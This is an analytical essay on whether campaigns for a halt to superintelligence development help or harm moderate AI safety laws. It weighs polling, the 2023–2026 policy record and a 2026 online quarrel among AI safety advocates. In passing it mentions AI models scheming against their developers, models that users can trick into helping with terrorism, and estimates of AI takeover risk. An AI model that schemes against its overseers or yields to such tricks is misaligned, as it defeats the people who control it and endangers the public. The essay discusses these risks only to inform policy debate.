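A direct test would be cheap. Researchers could have one group read MIRI's demand, have another read a moderate group's proposal, and then ask both whether they support compulsory testing. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Simpson and colleagues found for tactics, they would need roughly

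16 / 0.14² ≈ 800

people in each group. They could also check whether Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions, though they would need more people for that.

### What do polls say about a ban?

The figures that campaigners quote most often come from a poll that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released with its October 2025 statement. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent of US adults don't want superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, and that only 5 percent support fast, unregulated development.

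The polling firm's own report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), shows less lopsided results. The 64 percent combines two answers. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34 percent said developers should do so only after confirming that they can control it and make it safe. Another 16 percent were ambiguous, and 16 percent were content for companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. FLI's 5 percent seems to cover only those who chose "as quickly as possible", which would leave out the roughly 11 percent who chose normal business processes.

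In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, Tegmark says that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He gets that number by counting the ambiguous, the unsure and the business-as-usual group as opponents of a race.

Before answering, respondents read that superhuman AI might follow human-level AI within months or even weeks, and that critics warned of extreme risks while supporters promised enormous benefits. This description left out what enforcing a ban would require. People who chose "never" went further than MIRI does, but they had not been asked to consider chip inspections or sanctions.

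In the same poll, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people must have supported both. When a pollster makes people choose, they prefer regulation. The AI Policy Institute, a US research and polling group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online panels on June 10 and 11, 2026, for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It asked about a ban on systems more powerful than today's that would last until research proves them safe.

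| Choice offered in the AI Policy Institute poll | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78 to 8 percent |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66 to 21 percent |
| A ban or no regulation | 63 to 17 percent |

In the poll, mandatory standards beat a ban by three to one, so they can win as the moderate option. But they also beat no regulation by nearly ten to one, with 78 percent support, in a question that didn't mention a ban. Voters evidently didn't need a more extreme proposal to find standards reasonable. The poll can't show whether hearing about a ban first would have raised that 78 percent, though it had little room to rise.

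If so many voters want standards, the main obstacle in Congress is probably not that the public finds them extreme. If PauseAI is right that politicians hear too little from worried voters, a halt campaign could still help pass moderate laws by getting those voters to call their representatives. A campaign for moderate laws could do the same, unless volunteers are more willing to give their time to a halt campaign.

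### The record from 2023 to 2025

The events of 2023 seem to fit the argument. FLI's pause letter and Yudkowsky's call for a moratorium both appeared in March. In October, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government. The UK then held an international summit and set up an AI Safety Institute, and the US set up one too. By May 2024, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of such institutes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lists these steps as evidence that a fringe concern had become a mainstream priority in under three years.

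But the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction had also appeared in May 2023. It asked for no particular policy, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it. Politicians had also just seen ChatGPT and GPT-4. Any of these could have prompted the government action without the calls for a pause. And if an extreme demand makes a milder one look moderate, Yudkowsky's call for a moratorium should have helped FLI's proposal for a six-month pause. But no government adopted that pause, although about 60 percent of people polled supported it.

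Events in 2025 give the argument less support. MIRI's book, its draft agreement and FLI's statement all appeared between September and November, making calls for a halt or a ban louder than ever. Yet the US government was removing barriers for the AI industry, the European Union went on to delay and trim its AI Act, and Britain's promised AI bill stalled. Some US states did pass AI safety laws. Regulation might have weakened even more without the campaigns, but nothing in this period suggests that they did much to help moderate laws pass.

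There is also little sign that the public was becoming more worried about losing control of AI. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries found that the share concerned about this had fallen from 67 to 36 percent in two years.

### What caused the shift of 2026?

By September 2026, legislators in the US and UK had introduced or announced bills to ban superintelligence, and the heads of leading AI companies were calling for slower development. Possible causes include the Hugging Face incident in July, AI systems' growing role in AI research, warnings from company staff, and advocacy.

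The best evidence for the Hugging Face incident's effect on ordinary people comes from focus groups. The research firm Engagious had conservative and liberal men and women listen to arguments about AI and turn a dial to show their reactions. In July, its script cited warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. By August, the firm had replaced those warnings with an account of the incident. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that catastrophic risks no longer sounded like scaremongering.

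These were small groups, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. Most participants had not heard of the incident before, so it can't have changed most voters' minds by itself in its first month. Somebody had to tell them about it. The participants in July had also supported all six of the policies on offer, including incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Fear of disaster may matter less for moderate rules than for a halt. (Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if America regulated itself, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement.)

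The incident affected at least one executive, since Amodei cited it when he called for a slower pace. But Anthropic and OpenAI were already worried in June about AI systems building their successors, so their position began to change because the technology advanced. Neither concern involves MIRI or public pressure, though executives may not acknowledge, or even know, what influenced them.

The effect of staff warnings is harder to assess. The July letter showed governments that many people inside the companies wanted a way to slow down. Coxon's resignation reached a huge audience. It came too late to explain the Sanders–Casar bill, but it may have influenced Amodei's essay a few days later. Engagious tested warnings from chief executives, who have products to sell. Conservatives might have found an employee who quit more believable.

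Advocacy has its clearest effects in legislatures, where ControlAI had built up support before the incident. The group also learned to reach the public through other people's YouTube channels. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the videos on ControlAI's own channel from 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total by April, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. The legislators' signed support is clearer evidence of an effect, because views don't show that anyone changed their mind.

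ControlAI's success shows that campaigners can get a ban discussed, but not that moderate laws follow. ControlAI also deserves more of the credit than MIRI. Most plausibly, advocates already had contacts and draft bills when the incident, which political scientists would call a focusing event, gave politicians a reason to use them. The bills might have attracted little attention without the incident, and politicians might have responded to it with something other than a ban if advocates hadn't been involved.

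The companies' turn to pacing comes closest to what the argument predicts, which is that moderate measures will look more acceptable beside a demand for a halt. Both Amodei and Mowshowitz carefully distinguished pacing from a halt. MIRI and its allies may have made pacing look moderate, but the effort to distinguish the two also suggests that people who wanted a slowdown thought any association with a halt would lose them support.

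## Does demanding a halt damage coalitions built on conditional safeguards?

People who want AI companies to meet safety conditions often try not to sound as if they want AI development to stop. Some say that MIRI and its allies have made this necessary. They accuse halt advocates of attacking people who share their fears, putting off listeners whom a calmer speaker might have persuaded, and giving opponents of regulation an extreme demand to cite against modest bills. These charges need different evidence, because a campaigner who insults allies might still win over voters, and lobbyists might quote even a polite call for a halt.

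Halt advocates, in turn, accuse supporters of conditional safeguards of hiding how worried they are and making a halt look unreasonable by proposing milder measures.

### The quarrel of spring 2026

In spring 2026, an argument about this on X spread to LessWrong and drew in people from several of the organizations involved. Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI but posts his own views, had said that effective altruism had probably helped with the danger from AI, though he was very unsure. The argument began when someone asked him what the movement had done wrong.

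Bensinger answered that effective altruists had supplied early money and staff to two of the leading AI companies. He also accused them of planning how their words would sound instead of saying what they thought. He singled out Amodei and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people", who he said acted as if alignment were under control unless someone proved otherwise, but assumed that governments could not coordinate unless someone proved they could. Bensinger preferred the ordinary engineering rule that the builder must show a product is safe. He thought most people react to AI more sensibly than effective altruists do, by wanting to ban it.

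Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote parts of Plan A, replied that this was untrue. He pointed out that Karnofsky had publicly put the chance of doom at 50 percent and Amodei had given a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly". Neither man had said that everything except a pause was hopeless, but Alexander thought this was because they didn't believe it.

He then turned the accusation on MIRI, which in his view had helped start the race by introducing DeepMind to its funders, drawing Altman and Musk into AI, and getting Silicon Valley excited about superintelligence. He described AI safety as a portfolio of desperate strategies, any of which might work, and wrote that MIRI and some PauseAI people were "trying to sabotage every other strategy in the portfolio". If they had succeeded, he argued, Anthropic would not exist and no safety-minded people would have joined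 the other labs. In theory he supported the campaign for a pause, but he feared that any help he gave would go toward "knifing other safety advocates".

Alexander accepted that AI might then have arrived a couple of years later, but thought the delay would not have helped, because public alarm would have come later too. That conclusion is too strong, since researchers can use extra years to work on alignment or inspection methods whether or not the public is alarmed.

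A third participant, whom the others called Buck and who is almost certainly Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, criticized both accounts. He said Bensinger had merged two groups with different beliefs. He agreed that Anthropic's leaders tended to dismiss dangers that nobody could yet observe, and he thought it somewhat reasonable to accuse the company of the double standard. But he said neither criticism applied to the people who had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, such as Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, who had spent years thinking through future dangers in detail. He said he had never felt pressure from them to play down his own concerns.

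Shlegeris thought Amodei was reasonably honest but wrong. He estimated that Amodei puts the risk of catastrophic misalignment below 5 percent. That is compatible with the 25 percent that Alexander cited, because the future could go very badly in other ways, such as a dictator using AI to hold power permanently. If Shlegeris is right, some of what Bensinger took for spin was disagreement about the danger.

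Shlegeris also rejected the charge of sabotage. He wrote that MIRI spends almost all its effort on making people worry about misalignment and on arguing for pauses, which he generally favors, and very little on attacking other advocates. He attributed those attacks to anger and sincere disagreement, and called Alexander's claim about the origins of the race quite unfair. He objected instead that MIRI holds mistaken beliefs about the risk, which lead it to make unpersuasive arguments and bad recommendations.

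Both men then softened their positions. Bensinger apologized for sounding harsher than he had intended, called his wording needlessly confusing, and accepted that many rank-and-file staff at Open Philanthropy had very reasonable views. Alexander withdrew the claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists after Yudkowsky corrected him for mistaking staff members' posts for MIRI's own statements. He narrowed his complaint to PauseAI, Bensinger and "maybe sort of" Yudkowsky, so it now concerned the behavior of some halt advocates rather than MIRI as an organization.

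### When does disagreement become an attack?

Some halt advocates are hard on people who share their fears, and PauseAI broke with PauseAI US's leaders over this. One participant in the spring argument said that people constantly attacked them and pushed them toward strategies that would destroy their influence for almost no gain in safety. But a member of PauseAI UK replied to Alexander that the group spent essentially no time thinking about other safety advocates, and suggested that anyone who believed otherwise had probably seen too much of one account on X.

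Bensinger asked how his criticism was supposed to sabotage anyone. He doubted that a researcher at Anthropic would give up, or that the company would lose its lead, just because MIRI's staff said openly that all the labs were behaving atrociously. He also asked why it counted as cooperation when Amodei opened an essay by criticizing views like MIRI's and then dismissed coordination with China. The comparison is fair, because officials listen to the head of a leading AI company, and his doubts about an agreement probably hinder a halt more than Bensinger's posts hinder Anthropic.

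But criticism can also do harm by misdescribing potential allies. Bensinger published an earlier conversation in which Shlegeris asked him about William MacAskill's review of MIRI's book. Bensinger had read MacAskill as basically content with the status quo, believing that alignment was going well and the leading companies were sensible. Shlegeris said that, as far as he knew, MacAskill considered the companies reckless and put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 5 percent, a risk MacAskill thought far too high. Bensinger thanked him for the correction. Shlegeris thought MIRI's staff often made this mistake, taking someone's reason why a danger would probably not materialize as a guarantee that a plan would prevent it.

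Anyone who uses the word "sabotage" also assumes that the strategies in Alexander's portfolio would otherwise help one another. One participant, who had once supported the portfolio approach, argued that some of the strategies conflict. Companies, voters and officials can easily see some safety problems, and may hold back a model until researchers have solved them. If researchers solve only those problems and not the ones that are much harder to see, they remove the reason for delay, and a company may release a model that is still dangerous. On this view, good work by a company's safety team can make a pause less likely without making AI safe.

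Another participant doubted that companies delay releases for such reasons. Companies had released models, for example, even though users could still trick most of them into trying to help with terrorism. This participant would much rather have models that don't scheme against their developers than a temporary pause to fix models that do. But OpenAI's decision in September to suspend work on its strongest models suggests that visible problems can cause delay. Even so, it would be perverse to leave a known danger unfixed in the hope that it will frighten a company into stopping, unless that hope is very well founded.

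One commenter used a bargaining game to explain why each camp felt betrayed. Two players ask for shares *x* and *y* of a pie worth 100. If

*x* + *y* ≤ 100,

each gets what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. An even split is stable, because a player who asks for more destroys the pie and a player who asks for less simply gets less. But a split of 35 and 65 is stable for the same reason, so the game alone can't determine who is being greedy. Halt advocates and supporters of conditional safeguards have no agreed measure of what they owe each other, and both can sincerely believe that they are the ones cooperating. The commenter took Alexander's reluctance to support the pause campaign as a threat to destroy some of the pie unless MIRI's side treated his better.

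The quarrel did some damage to the coalition. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure wrote that the reply from Alexander, a critic of halt advocates, had made him seriously consider giving up his work on AI safety. He said he was exhausted by people denying that safety advocates faced any pressure to watch their words.

### Does the message put people off?

As evidence that MIRI discredits the cause, Alexander said he often heard from people who had been put off by MIRI but took AI risk seriously after reading him. He suspected that Amodei distanced himself from MIRI to reach people like them. The reports Alexander gets from these readers are probably accurate but unrepresentative, because people whom MIRI's book persuaded have no particular reason to write to him about it.

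Shlegeris thought Alexander blamed MIRI far too much, because Amodei's main audience has never heard of it. He thought Amodei has trouble convincing people mostly because they find a catastrophe within a few years implausible. Alexander still believed the public's stereotype of "doomers" came partly from how MIRI and PauseAI really behave.

Someone who briefs European ministers' advisers and senior officials supported Shlegeris's point with rough figures. About 2 percent of the policymakers this person meets know enough about the danger to have an opinion. Another 10 percent or so have heard something, mostly from people who dismiss it, and 88 percent have never discussed it. Only one policymaker had ever mentioned Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and he was probably sympathetic already. MIRI can't have put off many officials if most have never encountered its argument, though this also suggests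 that it hasn't persuaded many.

ControlAI's experience in Britain counts against the charge more directly. Gabriel Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, recalls that people warned the group about the risks of its approach and advised it to concentrate on current issues. It ignored them. In little more than a year it briefed over 150 lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign on extinction risk, superintelligence and binding regulation. That is a success rate of up to

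112 / 150 ≈ 75 percent.

Lawmakers who accept a briefing may be unusually open to the subject, and ControlAI did the counting itself. The lawmakers also endorsed binding regulation, not a halt on MIRI's terms. But far fewer would have signed if talk of extinction reliably made politicians back away.

A warning can also backfire if people believe only half of it. Alexander complained that in MIRI's early years, investors heard that AI would be enormously powerful and paid less attention to the part about it destroying the world. Bensinger called this a myth. He doubted that MIRI had sped up AI on balance, and said that in his 13 years there, fear of doing so had constrained everything he wrote. Another participant observed that people who plan their communications carefully, including those at Anthropic, have also generated plenty of excitement about AI. More tact might not have helped, because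 investors are attracted by the forecast that AI will become very powerful, and advocates of conditional safeguards depend on that forecast as much as MIRI does.

### Do other organizations secretly agree with MIRI?

In a 2024 announcement, MIRI's communications manager wrote that one of its reasons for speaking bluntly was that many people at organizations that seek compromise agree with MIRI in private but offer the public a "watered-down version". The announcement doesn't include their names or an estimate of how many there are.

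In 2023, Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and Gabe (probably Gabriel Alfour) had made a similar claim in an essay that accused many people in AI safety of lying. They said that too many people had told them it would be great if progress toward AGI stopped, but that this was infeasible and they would therefore argue only for what seemed achievable. They added that many company leaders also admitted in private that progress should stop. Leahy and Gabe considered it lying to hide such beliefs in ways that predictably misled the public.

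One reader objected that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage may campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and deceives nobody unless they deny wanting $20. Another reader asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy and on the companies' safety teams actually believed what Leahy and Gabe wanted them to say, and worried that such demands would lead people to treat honest disagreement as evidence of dishonesty. Leahy and Gabe quoted no one, so readers could not check how many people had made the admission or how strongly they had put it.

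Their best-known example, Paul Christiano, also weakened their case. They said the most conspicuous silence came from Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop responsible scaling policies, but a commenter replied that he had published his view on the same forum that day. Christiano thought a global, lasting and well-enforced pause that covered the production of some computing hardware could reduce the risk significantly, but he did not expect one without much clearer evidence of danger. He was less sure about a pause on large training runs in the West alone, for much the same reasons as Karnofsky.

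Christiano and Karnofsky therefore agreed with MIRI about what a well-coordinated world would do, and both said so publicly in writing, but they didn't agree that campaigning for it was the best use of their time. Someone who heard only the first half of that view in conversation could easily conclude that they secretly supported MIRI's strategy. Such misunderstandings probably explain some of the private agreement that MIRI reports, but nobody can tell how much.

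Some people do soften their message. Shlegeris accepted that certain effective altruists equivocate about their beliefs, though he thought Open Philanthropy's AI researchers did so less than many others. The clearest public example is Altman, a company head, at a US Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded him that he had once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then moved on to its effect on jobs. Altman talked about jobs as well. When Gary Marcus, another witness, pointed out that Altman had not revealed his worst fear, Altman said it was causing significant harm to the world. Both answers were milder than the statement Blumenthal had quoted.

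Bensinger proposed a stricter test for people like Amodei. He argued that a few alarming quotations prove little, so observers should consider a company's average statement and give more weight to the statements it publicizes most. He complained that Anthropic's front page had no prominent warning asking visitors to write to Congress. He also objected that Amodei, who expected very powerful AI within years, had told lawmakers that the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks" made them hard to approach through policy. The test is sensible, but Bensinger chose his own examples when applying it, the same weakness he had found in Alexander's defense.

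Habryka recalled that one former Open Philanthropy researcher used to favor playing down the danger, but he was only about 75 percent confident that she had done so in writing. Another participant had a chatbot search her published work, and it found no clear example. Such recollections are a poor substitute for records. An anonymous survey would be more useful if it asked staff at these organizations whether they wanted an enforceable halt and whether they had ever said so in public.

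### The charge against scaling policies

Leahy and Gabe also accused moderates of harming *them*. AI companies had begun to adopt responsible scaling policies, the voluntary form of a conditional pause. Leahy and Gabe said Amodei used these policies to present a moratorium as the most extreme of the extreme positions. They quoted the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's organization, which called its version a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing.

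Leahy and Gabe said this changed how other people treated them. Politicians, journalists and others had become confused about what the field believed. The two heard many times that they were in the minority and that most people around Open Philanthropy didn't want to stop AGI progress. Nobody had much reason to consider stopping if experts thought there was an acceptable way to continue.

Leahy and Gabe feared that a moderate offer would make their own look extreme, which reverses the fear of MIRI's critics that an extreme demand will discredit a moderate one. The effect they feared also resembles the radical flank effect that some halt campaigners hope for, and one reader of the essay welcomed them as a radical flank. But the moderates in this case were companies that had made promises and could benefit without any new legislation, and a halt campaigner does not want a radical flank that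 helps companies avoid legislation.

The accusation against Anthropic grew stronger in February 2026, when the company dropped its pledge to pause. The pledge had served for more than two years as an alternative to a moratorium. Bensinger went further and accused Anthropic of lying to the public by presenting the policy as a binding commitment. Dropping the pledge doesn't prove that it was insincere, since Anthropic may have expected its competitors to make similar ones. But anyone who decided in 2023 that a moratorium was unnecessary because companies had promised to stop in time can no longer rely on that promise.

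The accusation is weaker against Christiano. On the day the essay appeared, he also wrote that governments sharing his view of the risk should already be adopting rules that would often lead to temporary pauses. For example, they might require developers to add protective measures before training larger models, and some of those measures could take a long time. He saw scaling policies as a step toward regulation, though a company could still quote only the part about continuing to scale.

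### Have demands for a halt defeated any bills?

US states have considered several modest AI safety laws, so they are the most likely place to find one that halt advocates helped opponents defeat. California's SB 1047, the best-known failure, would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how people would use them. His objection had nothing to do with a halt. In the argument with Alexander, the PauseAI UK member said that MIRI had not killed this bill.

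A year later, in the same month that Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In December 2025, after FLI's statement and MIRI's draft agreement, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, but only once she had secured weaker terms. So calls for a halt were louder when the two milder bills became law than when the strongest one failed.

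The charge predicts the opposite, but this isn't strong evidence against it. SB 53 required less of companies than SB 1047 would have, which may be why it survived, and halt advocates might have weakened the RAISE Act without defeating it. To show such an effect, critics would need a legislator, governor or lobbyist who cited MIRI, PauseAI or a similar group when resisting one of these bills. Neither Alexander nor Shlegeris named one in connection with SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. Mowshowitz's recollection that opponents used FLI's 2023 letter in their attacks is more relevant, but it concerns years of public argument rather than a particular vote.

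Opponents can also make this attack without a demand for a halt. They can call the sponsors of a testing law doomers for mentioning catastrophe, as most advocates of conditional safeguards do. Halt campaigns could give opponents better quotations, but without those campaigns the sponsors would still have to explain why the tests were necessary.

A halt group could do more direct damage by lobbying against a weak bill, and MIRI has a reason to do so because it fears useless compromises. But other groups in the movement have supported measures short of a halt. FLI backed SB 1047, and PauseAI US seeks state safeguards as well as a treaty.
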